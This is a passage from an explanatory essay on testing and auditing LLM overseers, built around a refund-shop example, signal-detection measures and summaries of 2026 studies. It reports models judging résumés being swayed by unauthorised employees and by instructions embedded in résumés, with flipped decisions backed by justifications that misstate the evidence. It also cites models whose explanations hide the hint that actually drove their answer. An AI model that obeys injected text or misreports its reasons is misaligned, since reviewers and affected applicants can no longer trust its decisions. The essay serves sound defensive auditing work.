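The remaining option is to have experts answer the questions for a small share of the images and use their answers to estimate the rest. *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) to their comparison, starts from the observation that a vision-language model may misjudge a particular feature and still be good at recognising which images are alike. A statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the answers for each remaining image from the expert-labelled images most similar to it, and reports how uncertain each estimate is.

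Expert answers for as little as 1% of the images made the system's answers more accurate, and its probabilities better calibrated, than those of systems that relied on the machine alone. More expert answers improved the results further, especially when the system could select questions based on its own uncertainty.

For the refund shop, 1% of 10,000 old claims would be 100 claims, or 400 answers, which a clerk could probably finish within a few days. Her answers would bring the system's closer to hers, so that her later corrections would have the meaning the rule relies on. However, the rule in this method still receives graded scores, so some leakage could remain.

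## How an automated overseer can be tested and audited

The three views also differ on whether an outsider could tell that an automated overseer is failing. One argument for human correctors is that a shop can ask a clerk why she refused a refund, while a language model may give a reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An argument for automation is that an auditor can give a model the same claim a hundred times, changing one detail each time, without the model remembering earlier versions as a clerk would. Several recent experiments tested models this way and found failures that an accuracy score would have hidden.

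### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the refund shop's overseer reads each decision and either accepts it or objects. It can accept a wrong decision or object to a right one. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong decisions it objects to, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right decisions it objects to. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two rates into

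*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2,

where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28). The sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the overseer tells wrong decisions from right ones. It is zero if the overseer objects to both equally often. The decision criterion, *c*, measures how readily it objects. A negative *c* means that it objects readily, and a positive *c* means that it is reluctant to.

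Here are two invented overseers.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy if half of the decisions are wrong | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of the decisions are wrong | 90% | 82% |

Overseers A and B tell right decisions from wrong ones almost equally well, but B objects to right decisions twice as often. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong decisions would show little difference between them. In a shop where a tenth of the decisions are wrong, for every 1,000 decisions, B would object to 180 right ones and A to 90.

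An overseer with low sensitivity needs a better model or better evidence, while one with a misplaced criterion may need only a different threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a software tool. The models scored 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the cases that needed the tool and those that did not, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

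The same arithmetic applies to the people who corrected answers in Bogani and colleagues' experiments. The rates at which they changed wrong and right answers give a *d*′ of 0.57 and a *c* of 1.06 for the emails, and a *d*′ of 1.20 and a *c* of 1.04 for the birds. People were about equally reluctant to change answers in both experiments, but they were much better at telling wrong answers from right ones for the birds than for the emails. These figures are rough because they pool the people who made changes with the third who never did.

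A criterion measured on one set of cases is a poor guide to the criterion on another. If one test contains blatant errors and another subtle ones, the same overseer will get a lower *c* on the blatant ones simply because it catches more of them. Auditors should therefore compare overseers on the same cases. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule to compute the strength of the evidence in questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the rule warranted. When they reversed the question, so that no meant "use the tool", four of 16 models showed mainly a bias toward the word "no". The decision model Jev, which writes no words, was also biased against yes.

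Both formulas assume that right and wrong decisions vary equally in how suspicious they look. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for cases where they do not. This version needs hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, which auditors can calculate if the overseer reports its confidence.

### How a detailed account of the work changes an overseer

A program that submits its work for checking often attaches an account of the steps it took, which might lead an overseer to accept bad work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on five language models in *Beyond Accuracy*.

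One test used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In each task, a user wanted a restaurant that met several requirements. The overseer was given the candidate restaurants, some reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one, and when it failed one, a review given to the overseer always showed the problem. For example, one user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville, and a reviewer of the recommended restaurant complained about an $80 meal.

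The researchers varied how much the recommendation explained the work behind it and whether the reviews named the restaurant they described. The recommendation came with no explanation, a four-step summary, an account covering each requirement, or that same account plus a claim to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the claim was about the requirement the restaurant broke. Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. These are the combined results for reviews without names.

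| Account of the work | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Each requirement | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Each requirement, plus a double-check | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers given the accounts still caught nearly every error, and 98% of the time they named the requirement that the restaurant broke. But they rejected far more of the good recommendations. Each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a false alarm by about 1.44. Length alone does not explain this, because the longest account did no more harm than the next longest.

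The models differed greatly.

| False-alarm rate, from no account to the most elaborate | Reviews without names | Reviews with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% to 30% and 26% to 37% | no reliable change |

To find out why the overseers rejected good recommendations, Chen and colleagues had two language models sort the reasons given for all 934 false alarms. Two people sorted a sample of 103 and mostly agreed with the models. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, about 60% of the reasons were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that complaint. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it, and in most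 of the others, it cited evidence against the restaurant.

Naming the subject of each piece of evidence is an easy fix. If the refund shop's overseer receives photographs of three items from one order, each photograph should have a label naming the item it shows. A decision model does not produce an account of its work, so the half of the problem that involves such accounts arises only if the developer supplies one from another source.

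Sending low-confidence objections to a person would not have helped with Qwen3-Next, the worst overseer, because its average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). A confidence threshold could have helped with Gemma, which averaged 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for right acceptances.

The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed account prevented seven misses and caused 105 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the detailed account. Errors are rarer in most working systems. If a tenth of the recommendations were wrong, the same rates would mean 1.4 fewer misses and 189 more false alarms, and a miss would have to be 135 times as harmful.

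Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the criterion and left sensitivity intact. The shift is clear, but the test could hardly have shown a loss of sensitivity because the errors were so easy to spot. When an overseer catches every error, z(*H*) is infinite, and a standard correction replaces it with a finite value that depends on the number of trials. The steady *d*′ in the table partly reflects that correction. The 19 tasks also covered only restaurants, and both stable models came from one developer. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes the related point that strict instructions may reduce false objections by moving the threshold, by making the model worse at telling cases apart, or both, so a claim that sensitivity has not changed needs its own test.

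### When an overseer trusts an incomplete record

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found the opposite failure, in which overseers stop objecting. Their test used internet standards, which newer standards often replace. An overseer had to object if an answer cited a standard that was already obsolete on the date in the question.

For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one wrong answer that cited the old standard and three similar answers that were right. The first right answer cited the new standard, and the second cited the old standard at a date when it was still current. The third cited an old standard from a different pair, which a newer one had updated but not replaced. An overseer that objected to anything old would catch every wrong answer but also object to two of the three right ones. The researchers counted a catch only if the overseer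 gave the right reason. This rule mattered because Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard but never claimed that the standard was out of date.

The overseers could read a summary of both standards. In some runs they also received a line from an official-looking record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half of the entries from this record, and for a deleted entry, the line listed the old standard as still in force.

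| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 with a deleted entry | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every overseer did worse with the record than without it, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. A warning that the record was incomplete led three of the models to catch most of the answers they had missed, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 had stopped objecting to standards that a newer one had merely updated, but with the warning it again objected to eight of 48. The warning seems to have made the models ignore the record rather than weigh it more carefully.

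With a complete record, the overseers caught almost everything, but a few lines of code that looked up the entry would have done the same. Shah and colleagues tested one kind of document and do not claim that all models behave this way. Still, the refund shop could easily create the same conditions by giving its overseer a list of the supplier's fault notices. If the list lacks the batch with weak bases, the overseer may accept that the customer broke her kettle. To test for this, an auditor can delete some notices and check whether the overseer still uses the photographs.

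### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an overseer objects to all *n* wrong decisions in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the overseer misses one of the wrong decisions, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Wrong decisions tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be | Ordinary cases to review if 8% are wrong |
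|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 375 |
| 60 | 5% | 750 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,750 |

The numbers in the last column are large because the limit depends on the number of wrong decisions, and a fairly accurate system makes few of them. Auditors can save work by planting errors, for example by taking a case the system judged correctly and changing one answer. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, though, as they were in the restaurant tasks.

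The numbers apply to each question separately. If an auditor plants 60 wrong answers across seven questions, each question gets eight or nine. An overseer that catches all nine on one question could still miss more than a quarter of the wrong answers to that question. Testing all seven questions to the 5% level takes about 420 planted errors. That is a lot of work for seven questions, and few teams will do it for the 400 that fit in one request to OpenAI's service. Teams can start with the questions that most often decide the outcome.

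Repeated runs on the same case do not count as new cases. Chen and colleagues collected thousands of judgments but grouped them by task in their analysis because there were only 19 tasks. An overseer that caught the error in all 19 could still miss it in about 15% of new tasks.

An audit also needs to include correct decisions, to measure how often the overseer raises false alarms. If overseer A wrongly flags 10% of correct decisions and overseer B wrongly flags 20%, an auditor would need to test each overseer on about 200 correct decisions to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

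### What an auditor needs on record

An auditor who later investigates a decision needs to know what information the system and the overseer each received and what each did. The record for the kettle would look like this.

| Entry | For the kettle | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with its version | "Did the customer cause the damage?", version 3 | Separate bad answers from bad wording |
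| Model, with its version | The answerer's exact release | Rerun the case and notice changes after an update |
| Evidence shown | Message, photograph, order record | Check the answer against the case |
| Answer and probability | Yes, 0.70 | Measure calibration and detect leakage |
| Rule, with its version | Four questions, pay at 3 points | Recompute the decision |
| Correction | Yes changed to no | Measure hits and false alarms |
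| Author of the correction | A named clerk, or a model and its version | Compare overseers and assign responsibility |
| Reason | The crack is in the base, and she dropped only the lid | Check the correction against the evidence |

An audit needs to identify the model's version as well as its name. Dong and colleagues tested two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B and found that one was biased against answering yes and the other towards it. Switching from one release to the other might therefore reverse an overseer's bias, even if nothing else changed.

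The record should also keep findings separate from exceptions, as *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) recommends in an audit of language models that screen job applicants. If a customer caused the damage but a manager pays the claim out of goodwill, the record should still say that the customer caused it and list the payment as an exception. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the customer was blameless or the manager was generous, and anyone who uses old claims to write new questions will draw the wrong conclusion.

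*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a similar record. American agencies have to consider letters from the public about projects such as solar farms and nuclear plants, and experts spend a lot of time sorting the letters. The researchers' program, CommentNEPA, summarises each letter, extracts its concerns with supporting quotations, sorts the concerns into categories and summarises each category. A language model does one narrow job at each step, and ordinary code controls the order of the steps.

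A database stores every input, prompt, output and piece of feedback, and links each output to the ones it came from. A reviewer who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back to a concern, a quotation and a letter. The program also uses text matching to make sure each quotation appears in the letter.

This system must store its prompts because they keep changing. A language model writes several versions of the instructions for each step, and the program picks one at random, favouring those with better ratings. Most ratings come from an automated critic, which is in effect a language-model overseer. Experts rate a few of the same outputs, and the program penalises the critic's instructions by the square of the difference between the critic's rating and the expert's. This is meant to keep the critic's ratings close to the experts' while using little expert time.

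Raab and colleagues compared the program's work with experts' earlier work on 1,616 letters about four projects. They ran the program without expert feedback, so they did not test that part of the design.

| | Share of the program's choices that experts also made | Share of the experts' choices that the program also made |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences selected | 73.7% | 23.1% |
| Categories assigned to a letter | 38.1% | 49.9% |

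Experts had also considered most of the program's quoted sentences important, but the program left out more than three quarters of the experts' selections. Part of the gap arose because experts often marked long passages, while the program looked for the few sentences that best supported each concern. But the program also found a smaller share of the experts' selections in longer letters, and Raab and colleagues could not rule out that it was missing important information.

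The database would not settle that question, because it holds a full history of every concern the program extracted but no record of those it overlooked. To find those, a reviewer has to read some of the letters. Raab and colleagues also left open whether people can audit such a system on demand without too much extra work.

### Checking a record against fixed rules

Some requirements are about the order of events. The refund shop might require that nobody pay a claim before the system has checked the order number, or that a person eventually decide every claim the system defers. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that it is better to have a language model only label what happened at each step, and a program apply the rule, than to have a language model read the log and look for violations itself.

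They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. The rule about deferred claims becomes

□(deferred → ◇decided by a person).

After each event, the program rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be satisfied. For instance, once the system defers a claim, the remaining requirement is that a person decide it. If the remaining requirement becomes impossible to meet, the program reports a violation and lists the events that led to it. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every violation it reports is real if the labels are right.

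The method was tested on logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked and took measurements in simulated settings. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the program, matched or beat much larger models that judged the logs without it. Giving the larger models perfect labels did not reliably help them, so recognising single events was not their main difficulty. In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled simple rules over much longer gaps but lost accuracy on complicated rules.

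The study's models are now old, and newer ones may follow long logs better. A program that checks the rule exactly would still be cheaper and more predictable. Its weak point is its reliance on labels, which were right only 77% to 79% of the time in the package setting, though usually about 98% of the time in the other two. The refund shop would have less trouble with labels because its own software could log deferrals, corrections and payments directly.

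A rule that every claim must "eventually" be decided sets no deadline, so the program will never report a violation, even if a claim has waited a year. The shop should require a decision within a fixed time, such as five days. A log can also satisfy every rule about the order of events even if all the overseer's answers are wrong.

### Do the stated reasons match the decisions?

Reviewers are more likely to read an overseer's stated reason than any other part of the record. Roy and colleagues examined whether such reasons can be trusted when someone tries to influence the decision by having four language models judge invented résumés against job requirements. In some runs, an employee asked the model to change the outcome without having the authority to do so. In others, the résumé contained text addressed to the model instead of the recruiter.

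One test compared 2,191 pairs of judgments, with and without interference, in which the model's original decision was not the one the interferer wanted. In 93 pairs, the model switched to the interferer's preferred decision. All 93 had new problems in the justification, such as recording that an applicant met a requirement when nothing in the résumé showed it. Of the 2,098 pairs where the decision stayed the same, eight had new problems in the justification.

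When the résumé and the requirements stay the same but the decision is reversed, a model that was right the first time must either misstate the evidence or contradict itself, which makes the figure of 93 out of 93 less surprising. A reviewer who saw only the decision and a reason that supported it might find nothing wrong, but one who compared the reason with the résumé could have caught the problem. The eight other cases show that a model can resist the pressure and still leave a false statement on the record, which could mislead whoever considers the applicant next.

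Without protection, the models followed an unauthorised employee's request about 65% of the time. That rate fell to 6% when the instructions stated who could change what, and to about 1% when the system also marked the request as separate from its own instructions. Three of the four models also frequently followed instructions in the résumés when unprotected. Marking the résumé text as untrusted sharply reduced the problem in two of them but not in the third. Roy and colleagues advise that the surrounding software, not the model, should establish who is making a request and enforce limits on what that person may do.

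A model's stated findings can be wrong even without interference. When the researchers added a preferred qualification to a résumé and asked about it directly, all four models reliably found it. When they removed a required qualification, the models detected its absence between 26% and 87% of the time. Shah and colleagues' overseers had similar trouble with missing entries, so a test should include cases where the evidence needed for a yes is missing. An overall verdict can hide missing qualifications. One model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time.

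The same method can test for bias by changing a detail that should not matter. Changing the applicant's name made no reliable overall difference for three of the models, but the fourth scored some groups of American names differently from others. All four were also far more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it was presented second.

Even if an overseer's stated reason agrees with the evidence, it may not be what led to the decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes experiments in which models used a hint to reach an answer but did not mention it in their explanation. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help people or programs predict how the models will behave, although some are highly misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for a reason can change the decision. An auditor who turns explanations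 on only for the audit may therefore be testing an overseer that behaves differently from the one in use.

Using a second language model to check the overseer's reasons is unreliable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a benchmark in which model judges did little better than chance at spotting incomplete justifications for decisions made under rules. An auditor can test a reason more directly by changing the evidence it mentions. For example, if the refund shop's overseer cleared the customer for the stated reason that the crack is in the base, the auditor can submit the same claim with a photograph of a cracked lid. If the overseer still clears her, the location of the crack was not the reason for its decision.

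### A test plan for one overseer

These tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, and an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Test | Failure it finds | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter the system's own answers as if they were corrections | A rule that depends on leakage | Wrong corrections |
| 2. Enter the right answers for a sample of cases | A missing question or a bad rule | Anything specific to this overseer |
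| 3. Plant wrong answers among similar right ones, and score each question separately | Blind spots, and a criterion that is too strict or too lax | Mistakes subtler than the planted ones |
| 4. Vary the account of the work, the labels, the wording, the order, the names and the completeness of any record | Corrections that depend on presentation | Influences that nobody thought to vary |
| 5. Change the evidence that a stated reason relies on | Reasons that had no bearing on the correction | A mistaken belief that the overseer applies consistently |
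| 6. Try to influence the overseer, both as an applicant and as an employee without authority | Weak separation between evidence and instructions | Methods that the testers did not try |
| 7. Check the log against rules about order, authority and deadlines | Skipped steps, unauthorised changes and forgotten cases | Wrong answers recorded in the proper order |
| 8. Once the system is in use, have a person answer every question on a random sample of cases | Poor calibration, changes over time and confident mistakes | Rare failures, and mistakes that the person also makes |

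The first two tests do not involve the overseer, so the shop can run them before it pays for one. If one overseer does worse than another on the third test, the shop can swap their answers to one question at a time, as in the robot experiment, to find which question is responsible. The shop should repeat the third and fourth tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the wording of a question.

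An outsider needs the operator's help to carry out this plan. The first six tests require a way to submit cases and see the results, and the seventh requires the log. A company that buys a decision model can submit cases, but a customer whose claim the company refused cannot. She can see only the decision and perhaps a reason, so she can't determine whether the overseer objects too often or whether it can answer the question that decided her claim.
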